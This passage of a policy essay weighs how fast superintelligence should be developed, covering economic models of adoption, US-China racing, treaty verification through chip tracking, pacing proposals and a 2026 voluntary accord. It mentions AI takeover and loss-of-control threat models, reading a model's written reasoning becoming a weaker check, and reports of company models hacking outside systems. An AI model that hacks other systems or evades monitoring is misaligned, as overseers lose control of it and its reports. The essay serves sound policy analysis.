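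Companies left to themselves adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the harm. They may also start with the wrong uses, since AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company even if it is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

The economist Joshua Gans questions their assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people discover harms only by using AI, and they are more likely to notice them when more of the economy adopts it. They should adopt it fully straight away if they can reverse the decision, unless they are quite pessimistic, but partial adoption may be best if they can't. In the school example, if a trial in a tenth of the schools reliably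 exposed a bad tutor, it would be worth about 71, nearly as much as learning the truth for free.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His case is strong for these harms, because many of a new tool's problems appear only when people use it. His argument does not extend to a superintelligence that might take control. If adoption were irreversible and the possible harm were a thousand times the benefit, his own formula would rule out any adoption once the chance of harm exceeded about 0.15%. One can therefore support small, reversible trials of ordinary AI and still be very cautious about superintelligence.

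### Whether people would use the time for safety

Delay makes a launch safer only if people learn something in the meantime. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that people who cannot learn during a pause have little reason to pause unless they are extremely worried. Bostrom's formula implies the same when safety progress is slow.

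The central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan examines a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. The example starts from the same baseline as Gan's model of racing companies, with 18 months of development and a 75% chance of catastrophe, so a year's delay extends development to 30 months.

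Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they used all of a company's computing power and were as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months, which fits within 30. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator could not know in advance whether a year would be enough.

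Delay can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if safety research is productive enough. In one of Gan's plans, a company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of initial safety work are enough to meet the ceiling, and customers lose about 4%.

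How much a pause reduces risk depends on how the company uses its computing power. By Gan's figures, a 12-month pause cuts the later monthly risk by about 89% if the computing power that had gone to building stronger models goes to safety research. If the company instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, the same pause cuts that risk by only about 40%, and just as many people die of other causes during the pause.

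## Whether restraint is possible among rivals, and what kinds are proposed

The main practical objection to caution is that if careful developers slow down, careless companies or authoritarian governments may reach superintelligence first. A year's delay therefore makes people safer only if nobody uses that year to build the same system with less care.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the objection its best-known form in a series of essays in June 2024, which Rendall and colleagues discuss. He feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship rule permanently. He also took misalignment seriously, and treated it as a reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to work on alignment while AI was improving itself, whereas a country level with its rival would not have that time to spare. The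 United States, he thought, could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

The Trump administration wants the United States to lead in AI but has announced no plan for using that lead. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), President Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". He compared the warnings about AI to other fears he considers hoaxes, such as climate change. Three days later he said that working with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

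Some people who want to slow AI development accept part of the objection. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power by helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on how much delay a lead can buy. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed, while the follower moves at *c* times that speed. The follower catches up after *L*/(*c* − *s*) months, and by then the slowdown has set the leader back by

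*L*(1 − *s*)/(*c* − *s*) months.

If *c* is 1, this equals *L* for any value of *s*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay, whether the leader stops completely or works at half speed for a year. If export controls on chips held the follower to three quarters of the leader's old speed, working at half speed would allow twelve months of delay. If copying the leader let the follower work a quarter faster than the leader's old speed, it would allow only four.

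A longer lead would leave more time for safety work, but racing to get it also brings dangerous systems sooner. A country that gains six months on its rival this way and spends them on safety finishes no later than if it had not raced. It might still benefit, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a very capable system to study. But it would have to keep that system under control in the meantime, and its leaders would have to pause development once they had the lead.

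### What a race adds to the danger

Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose the race or start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it built, which would make winning worthless.

They argue that AI could lead to war partly because its capabilities are hard to measure. Rival governments can count each other's missiles and aircraft, but they cannot easily tell how capable the other side's AI is, or whether that AI has already broken into their own systems. Both could therefore enter a conflict expecting to win. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first, as states have done in the past. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is disputed.

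Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China and the United States would go to war over superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of it but less inclined to fight over it. That could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

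Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to stop anyone else from getting it, and a system that powerful would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Without such an advantage, coming second is not a disaster. This is a good reply to anyone who says the winner will dominate the world. It is less effective against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, which might be worth having but not worth a war.

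Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence might empower a dictator in the United States, so fear of permanent tyranny is not clearly a reason to seek an American victory regardless of the risks.

An example with invented figures shows how far the rivalry objection reaches. If both countries race, suppose that the United States gets there first 80% of the time and that the winner, whoever it is, keeps control 60% of the time. If the United States slows down alone, it gets there first only 40% of the time but then keeps control 90% of the time, while a racing China still manages 60%. If both slow down, the United States again comes first 80% of the time, and the winner keeps control 90% of the time. Let a controlled American superintelligence be worth 1 to the United States and an uncontrolled one 0. The average results depend on what a controlled Chinese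 superintelligence would be worth:

| | Chinese success worth 0 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| The US slows alone | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Both slow | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Racing is better than slowing down alone if a Chinese success is worth less than half as much as an American one. Someone who expects a Chinese success to bring permanent tyranny would value it at close to 0. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

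But slowing together is better than racing in every column. Rivalry is therefore a good argument against slowing down alone, but a poor one against agreeing to slow down together. In this example, the United States would not gain by cheating, since racing while China held back would be worth at most about 0.6. Katzke and Futerman call such a situation a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it can be confident that the other will too.

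These conclusions depend on how far haste reduces the chance of keeping control. If the winner of a race also kept control 90% of the time, racing together would be worth exactly as much as slowing together, so the rivals would gain nothing by agreeing to slow down. People who think alignment is easy can therefore favour racing without considering it reckless.

### The facts in dispute

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy has also been inconsistent. The US government has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips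 to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the two countries are competing for control of the world.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments can hide their intentions. A Chinese company could also reach superintelligence by staying a few months behind the Americans and continuing after they stopped, even if the Chinese government had not planned it. China's intentions may also depend on what Americans do, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

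In September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government trusted the other's reasons. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The suspicion is understandable, since a freeze would keep China in second place. When the two presidents met in Washington later that month, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A trailing country would gain from restraints on the leading one whether or not it feared AI, so Xi's position does not show that he would accept restraints on China.

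Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei applauded the agreement and describes the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development in either country, but it could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other.

The two sides also disagree about how careful the leader would be. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the American government treats safety as an important goal and uses its lead to pursue it. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. A president who refuses to slow down because his country is ahead is doing the opposite of what the plan requires.

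### Prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Their colleagues Scher and Abecassis, with two co-authors, have drafted an international agreement that would do this, possibly for decades, until someone can show how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. They would use security guarantees, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions to get other countries to join. Scher and colleagues think that if the two superpowers stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, it would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

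The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is severe, since training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times that many operations. People could keep using existing systems, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also accept that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. Accepting these drawbacks makes sense if a year or two of extra safety work would not be nearly enough, but someone who thinks it would be enough has little reason to support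 a ban lasting decades.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. *Reason* magazine, in a critical report in November, said the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objected that it would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Without a treaty, either law would restrain only one country, and Scher and colleagues estimate that this would gain about six months.

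### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

In the example above, suppose China might secretly break an agreement, leaving the United States to slow down alone. Even if a Chinese success is worth nothing, the agreement is better than racing as long as the chance of successful cheating is below two thirds. Verification therefore only has to be good enough that both sides would rather rely on it than race.

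Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few factories can make them. Governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track every new chip as it left the factory. At first, inspectors would have physical access to large data centres. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might replace some inspections by showing whether a chip was running an existing AI or training a new one. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

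By a rough calculation, that limit would slow down anyone cheating with one hidden rack of chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would reach the 10²² threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Cheating much faster would take many more chips, and a thousand racks would be hard to hide.

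This protection weakens as algorithms improve. If researchers found a way to get the same ability from a tenth of the computing, the hidden rack would need about ten weeks instead of two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research would be much harder to police than a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a town, because a better algorithm can fit in a notebook. This is more worrying if, as Kaplan says, recent gains have come mainly from algorithms. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement would delay the danger but not remove it permanently.

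An agreement also becomes harder to verify the longer governments wait to make one. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread, more factories may learn to make them, and AI may start improving itself too quickly for inspectors to follow. They admit the political will does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues say proposals for international control of AI face some of the same obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

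Rivals can cooperate in some ways without verification. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised or accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share solutions to alignment, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a method that makes an AI do what its owner wants also makes it more useful to that owner, including as a weapon, while a permissive action link does not make a warhead more destructive.

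### Pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

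Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what could be verified. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

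The plan assumes that alignment is difficult but manageable. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first. Under the lead formula, a six-month lead does not allow a year or two of delay unless something also slows China. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation. These aims conflict, since a government that cannot buy the best chips will suspect that a joint slowdown is meant to keep it behind. The Toda Peace Institute objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes require more than a coalition of democracies, and proposes a verification process under the United Nations.

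Amodei has also taken some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he thinks the world needs.

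Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts at 60 to 90 days. Such a rule sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations of self-improvement a year, while a 90-day wait allows at most four. The rule would not limit how far each generation surpassed the last, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger jumps, which would make it harder to learn from weaker systems. A required wait therefore needs to come with testing that gets stricter as the jumps get bigger.

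### Limits relative to human ability

Altman and Brockman propose to limit how far AI may surpass people, however fast it gets there. They argue in OpenAI's November statement that the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to Constantin, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

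OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), the quantity that developers lower in the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little computation and needs no human judges, and anyone with access to a model can check it on agreed text.

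Next-token prediction is less suitable for comparing machines with people. People are worse at it than even fairly small language models, which nobody considers superintelligent, so regulators would need some other way to find the score at which people could lose control of AI. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at planning or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. And a limit on each system's ability does not limit the number of copies. A million systems, each of which people could understand, might still take over most of an economy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

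The monitoring test is more promising because it concerns something people need to stay in control. OpenAI found that reading a model's written reasoning worked less well as a check on Astra than on the model before it, so a strict version of the test might already require the company to restore that check's effectiveness before going further. But the proposal commits OpenAI to very little so far because, as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

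### Voluntary controls

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a board committee should receive reports from everyone and see that problems are fixed.

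The accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

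Controls like these could help if disasters come mainly from bad management. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to the board might have brought it those warnings. The controls do much less about competition, because the board of a company that is losing customers has the same reason to hurry as its executives. They also don't bind rivals outside the accord, including every Chinese company.

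### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting AI companies decide how fast to go. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could suit the leader very well. Karpf concludes that readers should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

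Amodei's interests don't make his claims false, and many people who own no shares in an AI company have the same fears. Karpf's argument is much stronger when applied to who should make the rules, because a company that chooses its own pace will find it easiest to justify the one that suits it, even if everyone there is sincere. The proposed wait before self-improvement doesn't look designed to protect the leader, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier and so burdens the leading companies rather than those catching up. However, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. He can reasonably reply that a longer wait would hurt Anthropic too much unless rivals had to wait too, but that reply also supports Karpf's view that the decision should not be left to companies.

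Antitrust law is another reason for governments to decide. Rivals who agree to produce less are usually forming a cartel, which leaves customers with higher prices or worse products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

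The experts' caution makes sense if Karpf is right about incentives, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use that permission to protect their profits. A legal speed limit would avoid this problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves. It would also remove most of the commercial disadvantage of being careful within the country that passed it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, which matters while the president opposes new rules. But a state can regulate only companies within its jurisdiction, and a limit that applies in California but not in China does not answer the rivalry objection.
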